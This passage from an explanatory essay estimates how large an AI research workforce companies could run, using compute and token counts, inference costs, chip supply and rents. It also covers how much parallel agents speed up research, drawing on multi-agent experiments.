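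The way an agent works can matter as much as the model inside it. Lee's *AI’s memory boom faces a costly reality check* describes an experiment at KAIST, a South Korean university, in which an agent that kept reviewing and revising its answers used 136.5 times as much energy on the chips as an ordinary chatbot reply. An agent that explored several solutions at once used less than half that energy and was right 82% of the time, compared with 67% for the first agent. A company that switched to the second method could run more than twice as many agents on the same electricity.

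### Counting the agents a chip can serve

One can avoid tokens altogether by measuring how many agents a chip can run at once:

concurrent agents = number of chips × agents per chip

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run worldwide. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips can be made, so Li and Bye started from projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027. They calculated how many GB300s that memory could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each GB300 could serve. Epoch AI's full report gives 33 to 171 million concurrent agents if they all use frontier models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion.

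The number of agents per chip comes from tests such as Artificial Analysis's, which replays recordings of coding agents. A GB300 could serve 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro at once, compared with 1.4 on the older H200, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. At 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents suggests a world stock of about 33 million GB300s. The range for frontier models would then mean only one to five agents per chip.

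These figures are sensitive to how much text each agent has to keep in memory. Nvidia reports that requests in the recordings averaged about 27,000 tokens, including cached text. Epoch AI's index of chip performance assumes agents with about ten times as much in the cache. If memory were the only limit, such agents would need ten times as many chips. An AI researcher midway through a long project probably resembles the agents in the index more than those in the recordings.

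Li and Bye's total also assumes that every chip is installed and running agents. They note that delays in building data centres could keep some chips out of use. Companies will also need many chips for training and experiments.

### Why the answers are so far apart

| Method and source | Whose compute | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of training compute, Cold Takes | one company, hypothetical | about 300 million | copies running for a year |
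| Brain comparison, Epoch AI | OpenAI, 2025 | about 100,000 | brains running nonstop |
| Tokens, Epoch AI | OpenAI, 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) | workers, on tasks AI can do |
| Tokens, Chan and colleagues | OpenAI, 2026 | 20 million (2 to 200 million) | AI researchers |
| Serving capacity, frontier models, Epoch AI | world, chips shipped 2025–2027 | 33 to 171 million | concurrent agents |
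| Serving capacity, cheaper model, Li and Bye | world, chips shipped 2025–2027 | about 1.9 billion | concurrent agents |

Even for one set of chips, estimates differ by up to 800-fold depending on how much compute each worker is assumed to need. OpenAI's 2025 stock could run 100,000 workers if each needs as much compute as Carlsmith estimates the human brain uses, or a million using Karnofsky's lower figure. It could run 2.4 to 24 million based on GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks, and 80 million if each worker needs only as many tokens as a person thinks in a day.

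Karnofsky's total is so high because the stock of compute is large, even though each worker uses a fair amount of it. Spread over a year, 10^30 calculations is about 270 times the daily compute that Denain's group thought OpenAI had for running its models.

The estimates also use different units. A concurrent agent can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee, so Li and Bye convert their frontier agents into the working hours of 140 to 700 million people. The token counts start from everything the chips can generate in 24 hours, so they already include nights, and multiplying them by four would count those hours twice.

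The token counts based on real tasks seem the most trustworthy for a single company, because they include the false starts and long-winded reasoning that add to the tokens an AI uses. The count based on human thinking speed leaves these out. If a model had to write 1,000 tokens to achieve what a person does with one, that count would be 1,000 times too high. After a correction for reading, the task-based counts give roughly one to ten million AI researchers for a company like OpenAI, if human-level AI takes no more compute to run than present models.

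Even the low estimates are large compared with the human workforce. Denain's group put the total staff of all frontier AI companies at around 10,000, many of whom are not researchers. The brain comparison implies that OpenAI alone could run ten times that many AI researchers.

### Fewer copies that think faster

A company can also use its chips to run fewer AI researchers at a higher speed. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how this might look in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By the end of that year, the leading company has the equivalent of 15 million H100s and uses 6% of them to run AI researchers. The forecast's summary gives about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second. Its detailed table for the same quarter gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, or about 32 times human speed. Multiplying copies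 by speed gives the equivalent of 50 million human-speed thinkers using the summary's figures and 19 million using the table's.

Dean illustrates the choice with 1,000 specialised chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory that it can read at 720 terabytes per second. The model has 10 trillion weights, which take up five terabytes. To run as many agents as possible, the company puts the whole model on every chip and uses another 11 terabytes for the caches of 440 agents. For each of these agents to write one token, the chip has to read the weights and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total, which it can do 45 times per second. The 1,000 chips therefore run 440,000 agents at 45 tokens per second each.

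To run faster copies, the company spreads the model over groups of ten chips and gives each group only ten agents. A group can read 7,200 terabytes per second, and with so few caches, it has to read only about 5.3 terabytes for each round of tokens. Each agent can write about 1,350 tokens per second if the connections between the chips are fast enough. But the company's 100 groups run only 1,000 copies in total.

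The fast copies are 30 times as fast, but the company can run only 1/440 as many. Its total output drops from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million, because each group reads the full set of weights to serve ten agents instead of hundreds. This loss of output grows steeply towards the highest speeds. Even the slow copies think more than three times as fast as a person, using Dean's rate of 10 words per second for human thought.

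Dean assumes that each agent keeps an average of only 20,000 tokens in the cache. At the 262,000 tokens assumed in Epoch AI's index, a chip would have room for about 34 agents instead of 440. The figures for late 2027 also depend on the scenario's rapid research progress, which shrinks the best model from 10 trillion weights to two trillion within the year. For the first quarter of 2027, before most of that progress, Dean projects 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second, equivalent to about five million people thinking at normal speed.

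The 6% is a guess about what the company would choose. Dean thought a larger share would produce more research labour than the remaining chips could supply with experiments. By Epoch AI's count of 33 to 171 million frontier agents, a company with a fifth of the world's chips that used 6% of them this way would have about 400,000 to two million agents. Dean's 600,000 copies are within that range, although they are probably much faster than Epoch AI's agents.

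In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt imagines a smaller workforce of 20,000 copies at the point when AI research becomes fully automatic, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and working at 50 times human speed. Greenblatt multiplies the number of copies by their speed to get the equivalent of a million researchers. Dean's speed figure covers only speed of thought, but Greenblatt's 50 is rounded down from 60, the product of four factors: three for working around the clock, five for thinking faster, two for better coordination, and two for varying the effort per task or handing work to a faster model that uses less compute.

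Speed is easy to count twice when estimating the size of an AI workforce. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He is counting copies, so it makes sense to multiply their number by their speed. A token count already includes speed, because a researcher who does 50 days' work in one day also uses 50 days' tokens. Taken at face value, the 20 million researchers estimated by Chan and colleagues could therefore be 20 million working at human speed or 400,000 working 50 times as fast, minus whatever capacity the company loses by serving fewer agents per chip.

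An AI company can also run fewer copies in exchange for better ones, so counting copies misses part of what it gains. Greenblatt measures progress in effective compute, which treats better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Greenblatt guesses that with each tenfold increase in effective compute, a company could run three times as many copies, and each would think 1.25 times as fast and be a better researcher. The improvement in research ability would be about the difference between the 1,000th-best person in a field and the 50th-best.

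## How soon an organisation could afford a very large workforce

Most of these headcounts assume today's running costs, but the first human-level AI may cost far more to run. A company might reach expert level early by having its model reason for longer or make many attempts at every task, but it could then afford to run only a few AI researchers. How soon it could run many more would depend on how quickly the cost fell, how much money it had, and how many chips that money could buy.

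### What the first expert-level AI might cost

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this case in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. Greenblatt supposes that the first AIs to match top human experts at work such as AI research cost ten times as much as the experts. If an expert costs $300 an hour, the AI costs $3,000 for the same work.

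OpenAI was then spending about $5 billion a year on compute, or $570,000 an hour. If that triples every year for three years, it reaches about $15 million an hour:

$15 million ÷ ($300 × 10) = 5,000 AIs running at once

Each AI works about four times as many hours as an employee, so together they do the work of 20,000 people. Earlier estimates for the same moment, including Karnofsky's, were in the tens or hundreds of millions. OpenAI's spending has since roughly followed the assumed path. It reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025 and plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

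The tenfold premium is only an illustration. Greenblatt adds that a company might not want to run its AIs at expert level even once it could, because the same compute might achieve more if spread over more tasks with less reasoning on each.

Whether AI labour is getting more expensive relative to human labour is disputed. METR's tests show that AI agents can complete increasingly long software tasks, but a graph of task lengths does not show what the agents cost. The philosopher Toby Ord found moderate evidence in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the best agents cost more and more for each hour of human work they replace. If so, the first AI able to do months of research might be very expensive to run.

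Redwood Research came to the opposite conclusion by comparing the cost of AI and human labour on the same tasks. For tasks of the length that a frontier model completes half the time, the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen from one model to the next. Among the tasks that models completed, this ratio was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks AI could handle doubled about every three months.

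These results suggest that a tenfold premium is pessimistic for software engineering. They are weaker evidence about choosing what to work on, where a company might be most tempted to pay for much more reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best models through the same tests rises each year, but even a rapidly rising cost can be small compared with a salary.

An expensive phase might not last. Greenblatt notes that GPT-4o mini was roughly as capable as GPT-4 and about 100 times cheaper, and was trained around a year and a half later, so costs fell about 20-fold a year. This example is hand-picked and may overstate the usual rate, but Greenblatt expects faster AI research to more than offset that. If costs fell 50-fold a year, the 20,000 researcher-equivalents would become a million within a year.

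Greenblatt told a reader that it seemed plausible the phase of few, expensive AIs would last three months or less. Even if costs fell 50-fold a year, they would fall less than threefold in three months, so that answer makes sense only if the first AI researchers find large savings very quickly. Greenblatt still thinks a short expensive phase would matter. Once expert-level AI was cheap, the money that had paid for the first expert-level AIs could pay for AIs well beyond human ability.

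Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* makes a similar reply to Ord. Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out, so his comparison could not show how much cheaper the same abilities later became. Running costs can be a serious burden at first and then stop being one.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's first human-level AI costs $1,000 to do an hour of a researcher's work. That is a third of Greenblatt's figure, but 100 to 1,000 times what GPT-5 cost on a programming task that would take an engineer an hour. Buyers were paying about $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, each AI researcher would use about 365 H100s.

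The company spends $4 billion a year on AI researchers, and a full-time researcher works 2,000 hours a year:

$4 billion ÷ ($1,000 × 2,000) = 2,000 researcher-equivalents

This is a useful number of researchers but not an extraordinary one. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees across all roles at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

The table shows how the workforce would grow at three of the rates of price decline given earlier. The slowest rate includes only better chips, which raise performance per dollar by 49% a year. The middle rate adds the better algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues measured in open-weight models, for a combined factor of 4.6 a year. The fastest is Roodman's rate, at which the price of a fixed score falls 47% per quarter.

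| Yearly budget | What lowers the cost | After one year | After two years | Time to reach one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion, constant | chips only | 3,000 | 4,400 | 15.6 years |
| $4 billion, constant | chips and algorithms | 9,200 | 42,000 | 4.1 years |
| $4 billion, constant | 47% fall per quarter | 25,000 | 320,000 | 2.4 years |
| $4 billion, tripling each year | chips only | 8,900 | 40,000 | 4.2 years |
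| $4 billion, tripling each year | chips and algorithms | 28,000 | 380,000 | 2.4 years |
| $4 billion, tripling each year | 47% fall per quarter | 76,000 | 2.9 million | 1.7 years |

With a constant budget and better chips alone, the company has 4,400 AI researchers after two years, which is fewer than Anthropic's present staff. At Roodman's rate it has 320,000, and an hour of research costs about $6. GPT-5 cost $1 to $10 for an hour's programming, so even in this row human-level AI would not have to be cheaper than today's models.

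Growth could also be faster, because prices fall fastest for new abilities. At the rates Roodman found for these, a constant budget would support a workforce of 74,000 after one year and about 670,000 after two. But the middle rate is probably the better guide for a company that runs its own model, because it excludes price cuts that come from falling profit margins. None of the rates includes savings that the AI researchers might discover.

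When only chips improve, a growing budget makes a large difference, but the company still needs more than four years to reach a million researchers, and by then it is spending about $380 billion a year on them. At Roodman's rate, it reaches a million in under two years, while spending about $26 billion a year. So a company relying on cheaper chips can afford a very large workforce only if it also becomes extremely rich. If the price of a fixed capability falls rapidly, a leading AI company can afford one on its existing budget.

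The rate of decline also determines how much the starting price matters. If the first human-level AI cost $10,000 an hour, the company would start with only 200 researchers. At Roodman's rate, it would reach the original 2,000 in 11 months. With better chips alone, that would take nearly six years.

### What AI companies spend

For the largest AI companies, $4 billion is a modest sum. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, so the tripling budget in the table is in line with recent growth.

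Revenue pays for much of this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter. But it has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute, equipment leases and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns*. Only about $70 billion of that is due within a year, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic can probably pay for the rest only if its revenue keeps growing quickly.

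Investors have lent against that growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt financing data centres and chips for Anthropic, which was earning less than $9 billion a year when it announced the project. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, guarantees $30 billion of that part. Lenders provided the remaining $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest.

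According to the analysis, money is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of compute. But it was published in August, and AI shares fell sharply in October, when investors began to question whether heavily indebted data-centre operators could earn enough to repay their loans. If lenders withdrew, budgets might stop tripling. In the worked example, a company with a constant budget would still have 42,000 AI researchers after two years at the middle rate.

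### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A company can add compute faster than the world does by taking over chips that others were using. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers were using at the end of 2025, including chips they rented:

| Developer | Millions of H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
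| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI chips, and all five developers combined probably used less than half. The rest were used to recommend videos and advertisements, run open-weight models, generate images, or do other work for cloud companies' customers.

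One organisation can quickly rent some of these chips from another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone had a quarter as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

AI companies can't keep growing by taking a larger share of the world's compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it every year while the world's total tripled, Epoch AI calculates that they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's. To keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if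 AI were already speeding up the whole economy dramatically.

World production of computing capacity is also growing quickly, though more slowly than before. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

### How long it takes to add more chips

The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make. This memory accounted for 63% of the component cost of AI chips in 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. Chip makers also need separate, specialised factories to join the memory and processor in a single package.

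Long projects also strain memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, running the large open-weight model Kimi K2.6, could have generated 20 billion tokens per second if each request contained 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million per second if each contained 128,000.

Chips also need buildings and electricity. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much as a large power station produces, costs around $38 billion to build and equip. Few sites have both the permits and the large power connection a data centre needs. Anthropic therefore spread the money it borrowed across five sites with several developers, who could build at the same time.

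An earlier essay from Epoch AI estimates how long each kind of expansion takes:

| Size of investment | What it requires | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about six months |
| $3 billion | building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
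| $30 billion | upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. The essay predicted that this would soon slow the growth of AI companies' compute, partly because investors would want to see what one round of spending earned before they paid for the next. OpenAI's spending was then growing about 2.2-fold a year, and that growth has since sped up. The estimated waits may also be too long for a company in a great hurry, since xAI built Colossus in 122 days when such projects typically took one to two years.

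Even so, a company that could suddenly use ten times as many chips could not get them immediately. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its supply in 2026, it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. So for the first year or two after human-level AI, a company would mostly be using chips that it had already ordered or could take from somebody else. It could use a more efficient model without this wait.

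### Customers, training and rising rents

A company can use only some of its chips to run AI researchers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and the rest for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers. The research share also has to cover training and experiments.

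The company could divert chips from customers to AI researchers, but it would lose revenue. Anthropic's $2.7 billion of compute for customers brought in about $4.5 billion, or $1.67 per dollar of compute. At that rate, moving $4 billion of compute from customers to AI researchers would have cost it about $6.7 billion in sales. That lost revenue is the cost of the workforce, even if the company has already paid for the chips.

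Companies are already using more of their compute to run their own AI workers. At the prices outside customers would pay, the cost of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That pace can't continue for long, but it shows that spending on AI researchers can grow much faster than a company's total budget while it is still a small share of that budget.

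If AI labour becomes more profitable, the chips that run it should become more expensive, and this has already begun. Rents for Nvidia's H100 rose by about 35% between January and October 2026, and those for the newer H200 more than doubled, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. These increases are unusual because chips normally lose value as they age. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* linked an earlier rise to demand for coding agents and to newly funded AI companies seeking chips. In the worked example, a 35% increase in rent would cut the workforce from 2,000 to about 1,500 if the company paid market prices and nothing else changed.

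Investment has not caught up with demand. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Axios judged in *AI's compute wars* (2026) that even this would not buy enough compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to generate them with a given model has grown 3.4-fold a year. More efficient models will close part of that gap, but they will also add to demand by making new uses of AI affordable.

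*Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that if one H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year at present salaries. That is 15 times the market rent the essay uses, or about ten times the rent at $2.74 an hour, which comes to about $24,000 a year. Google already pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, which is about $11 per chip per hour, roughly twice the market price.

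A company with such an AI could run each AI researcher on one chip and little electricity, but each would still cost about as much as a human engineer, because the company could have rented out the chip for that sum. The essay acknowledges that ten million extra software engineers might make each one less valuable, so chip rents need not rise as far as present salaries suggest.

*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* sets out two principles that lead to opposite conclusions about the price of AI labour and chips. One is that skilled workers keep finding valuable things to do however many of them there are, so AI labour and the chips it runs on should stay expensive. The other is that manufacturers make more of whatever sells at a high price until it becomes cheap. Both could hold at different times, because factories take two to five years to respond to high prices. Rents could therefore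 stay high through most of the period in the worked example and fall later.

A tenfold rise in chip rents would cut the company's workforce to a tenth if it paid the market price. Falling costs would make up for that in 11 months at Roodman's rate, or in about 18 months at the middle rate. A company with long contracts would keep paying the old price for its chips in the meantime, so AI companies have a reason to order far more compute than they need today.

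Higher rents would move the world's existing chips to whoever could earn the most from them. If that were a company automating AI research, its workforce could grow faster than the world's supply of chips. But the same AI might also be able to do the work of programmers, lawyers and engineers, and the company's own customers might then offer more for the use of its chips than it expected to gain from research.

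## What more researchers working in parallel add

A company that goes from 1,000 human researchers to a million AI researchers has a thousand times as much research labour, but its research will probably not go a thousand times as fast. Some researchers will repeat one another's work, others will have to wait for results they need, and all will spend time finding out what the rest have done.

### The parallelisation exponent

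Economists usually sum up these losses in a single number, the parallelisation exponent λ (lambda):

pace of research ∝ N^λ

N is the number of researchers working at once, and λ determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0, the extra researchers add nothing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats λ as a possible penalty for working in parallel and assumes it is at most 1.

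| λ | Speed-up from twice as many researchers | Speed-up from 1,000 times as many | Increase in researchers needed to go 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 16 | 316-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 126 | 27-fold |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 178 | 22-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 10-fold |

Even if λ were 0.4, the company would do as much research in one year as it used to do in 16, provided it also had enough compute for all the experiments.

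Published models use different values. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, uses 0.4 for software research to derive its default settings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75 for technology in general. For a thousandfold increase in researchers, 0.75 gives a speed-up 11 times as large as 0.4 does.

History does little to show how much additional parallel researchers add. If a field's progress slows while its workforce grows, the researchers may be getting in one another's way, or the remaining ideas may be harder to find. *GATE* notes that the most reliable estimates measure only the two effects combined. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research spending, which suggests a λ well below 1.

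The historical increases in research effort were also far smaller and slower than the one considered here. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, or about 36-fold in 85 years. A company automating its research might see a larger increase in a year or two. It would presumably start by assigning the tasks that are easiest to divide, so λ could fall as the workforce grew.

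Real projects contain steps that have to happen in order, which limits how much extra researchers can speed them up. The formula also leaves out this limit, and implies that for any λ above zero, enough researchers could achieve any pace. Suppose a project would take one researcher ten months, and one of those months consists of steps that each depend on the result of the step before. A thousand researchers could share the other nine months' work and finish it within a day, but the project would still take at least a month, so no number of researchers could make it more than ten times as fast.

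### A ceiling on useful researchers

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a limit of this kind to the standard model in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The article summarises a longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

One of Trammell's examples is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. If they had an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, so more engineers could do useful work.

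Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. The term covers anything that helps researchers divide up a problem, work on the parts at the same time and put the results back together, including software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In the model:

effective research effort = researchers available, or researchers that present technology can put to use, whichever is smaller

In the earlier worked example, a company's workforce grows from 2,000 to 320,000 in two years as the price of a fixed capability falls. Suppose the company can use at most 20,000 researchers at first, and that this ceiling triples every year. The ceiling makes no difference in the first year. By the end of the second, the company can use only 180,000 of its 320,000 researchers, and from then on its research effort grows only as fast as the ceiling, however cheap AI researchers become.

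The long-run outcome depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the ceiling never matters and the standard model's results hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates into an explosion, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

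Trammell does not estimate where the ceiling is today, and thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past. If so, historical data would be little help in locating the ceiling, because research rarely reached it. The model therefore shows a gap in the usual argument for an explosion, but it gives no particular reason to expect a slowdown at 10,000 researchers rather than ten billion.

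To help narrow this down, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Because every group would start from the same point and have the same amount of time, the results would separate the effect of group size from the effect of ideas running out. Researchers could then see at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Trammell also suggests reviewing past improvements to such a program to see which ones build on earlier ones. Those probably had to come in order, while independent improvements could have been made at the same time.

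Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, ran a similar test at Microsoft Research on software development rather than AI research. Teams of 1 to 1,024 agents had six hours to recreate an existing program without internet access. For pandoc, a document converter, the version built by one agent passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. The score did not reach a ceiling, but the last eightfold increase in agents added only four percentage points.

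The time taken gives a rough value for λ. Eight agents first passed 30% of the tests at the 90-minute check, and 128 agents at the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents therefore took a third of the time:

λ = log 3 ÷ log 16 ≈ 0.4

This estimate is imprecise because the checks were too far apart, and it covers only one program. But it matches the more pessimistic of the published values, even though the agents had good tools for working together. They had no manager, so each agent chose its own tasks, announced them to the others and merged its finished work into a common version. In the largest team, some agents came to specialise in merging others' work.

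### Advantages over human researchers

AI researchers may lose less from working in parallel than people do. A new copy can start with the same weights and context as an experienced one, and copies can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce one large jump in the number of researchers who can work together, after which further increases would again depend on better technology.

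Keeping up with colleagues' work is a burden in large fields. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, modelled researchers who divide their time between producing new knowledge and absorbing what others have produced. As the community grew, each added researcher sped up progress by less, and researchers did better by spending more of their time absorbing. AI researchers would face the same trade-off, but they read much faster.

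AI researchers can also think faster, which shortens steps that adding more researchers can't. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, make the same kind of comparison as Chan and colleagues, but vary how much time the researchers have as well as how many there are. They argue that if a company with today's compute, fewer researchers and much less time would make far less progress on algorithms, a company with many fast AI researchers should make far more. The argument is more convincing for speed than for the number of researchers, because a faster team can carry out the same steps in the same order.

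The value of λ determines how many agents a company should give up for speed. In Dean's example, the same 1,000 chips could run either 440,000 agents or 1,000 agents that were 30 times as fast. If the pace of research is proportional to speed × N^λ, the small, fast team makes progress 2.6 times as quickly as the large one when λ is 0.4, but less than half as quickly when λ is 0.7. The two teams progress at the same pace when λ is about 0.56. This calculation overstates the fast team's progress, because its experiments would not run any faster and it would spend more of its time waiting for them.

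Trammell points out that AI researchers could improve in judgement much more quickly than people can, and a company whose researchers choose better experiments needs to run fewer. AI researchers also would not leave to found competitors. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and this is the hardest problem to dismiss. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Neural networks are easier to alter than brains, though, so developers may eventually be able to build AI teams that think in more varied ways than any human team.

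### Getting copies to try different things

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 agent-hours of work that cost about $18,000.

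Each agent received a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. The group also ran nine agents without these suggestions, and they soon settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), these nine agents still scored almost three times as high as the people had, but made much less progress than the agents with different starting points.

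Giving each agent a single vague hint removed much of the sameness in their work, but writing a million hints would be much harder than writing nine. When Wen's group had Claude produce a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the ideas clustered around the same few approaches, and the agents did much worse. A fixed workflow also held the agents back, because it pushed them into full training runs before they had tried a test that used little compute. Sharing findings worked best when each agent had a complete local copy to browse, since a keyword search finds only what an agent already knows to look for.

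Agents can also get stuck because of their own earlier work. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four parallel agents that had the same total budget. The four did better on three of the four tasks and about equally well on the fourth, improving the training of a small language model. Even a tie favors parallel work here, because four agents can use the same budget in roughly a quarter of the time. *From Search to Research* (2026) likewise found that parallel search beat sequential search on 50 quantitative finance tasks, with the same number of attempts.

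But all of the agents in Tan's experiments made smaller and smaller changes as their records grew. In a programming contest, the parallel agents' average best score rose by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget. Letting agents see one another's solutions did not prevent this. Restarting with only the best solution worked much better. From the same stalled state, a team of four that restarted this way improved by an average of 9.2% over its next 30 proposals per agent, compared with 1.4% for a team that carried on, and it spent about 40% less. A company could adopt this parallelisation technique in an afternoon, though the results varied a good deal from run to run.

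Organising agents well can help more than adding agents. In the experiments in *AutoScientists* (2026), the largest team never performed best. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared ways of organising agents that rewrite code to run faster on AI chips. When agents shared their experience and had specialised roles, the code took 2% to 28% less time to run than when they worked independently. Agents that shared experience but had no specialised roles did worse than agents with both on every task that could be compared.

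### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a much larger team, of about 10,000 agents, worked on a famous problem in mathematics. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth force acts on it. They finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) covers the resulting dispute over credit with mathematicians working on related problems.

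To keep the agents from all doing the same thing, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to disprove it, and encouraged the groups to take different approaches. Meanwhile, in about 50 hours, a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them this solution to build on. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way.

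The work on this problem took about 130 billion output tokens. Chan and colleagues count half a million tokens as one researcher's day, so this amounts to 260,000 days, or about 1,000 years of full-time work. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so most of their reasoning never reached another agent directly. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, of which this problem's share would be about $6.5 million.

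The result shows that a company can keep thousands of agents working on one hard problem for days without the effort breaking down in confusion. It does not give a value for λ, because OpenAI did not report how long 100 or 1,000 agents would have taken on the same problem, and because it switched the agents to a better model version during the run.

### Why AI research may be harder to divide

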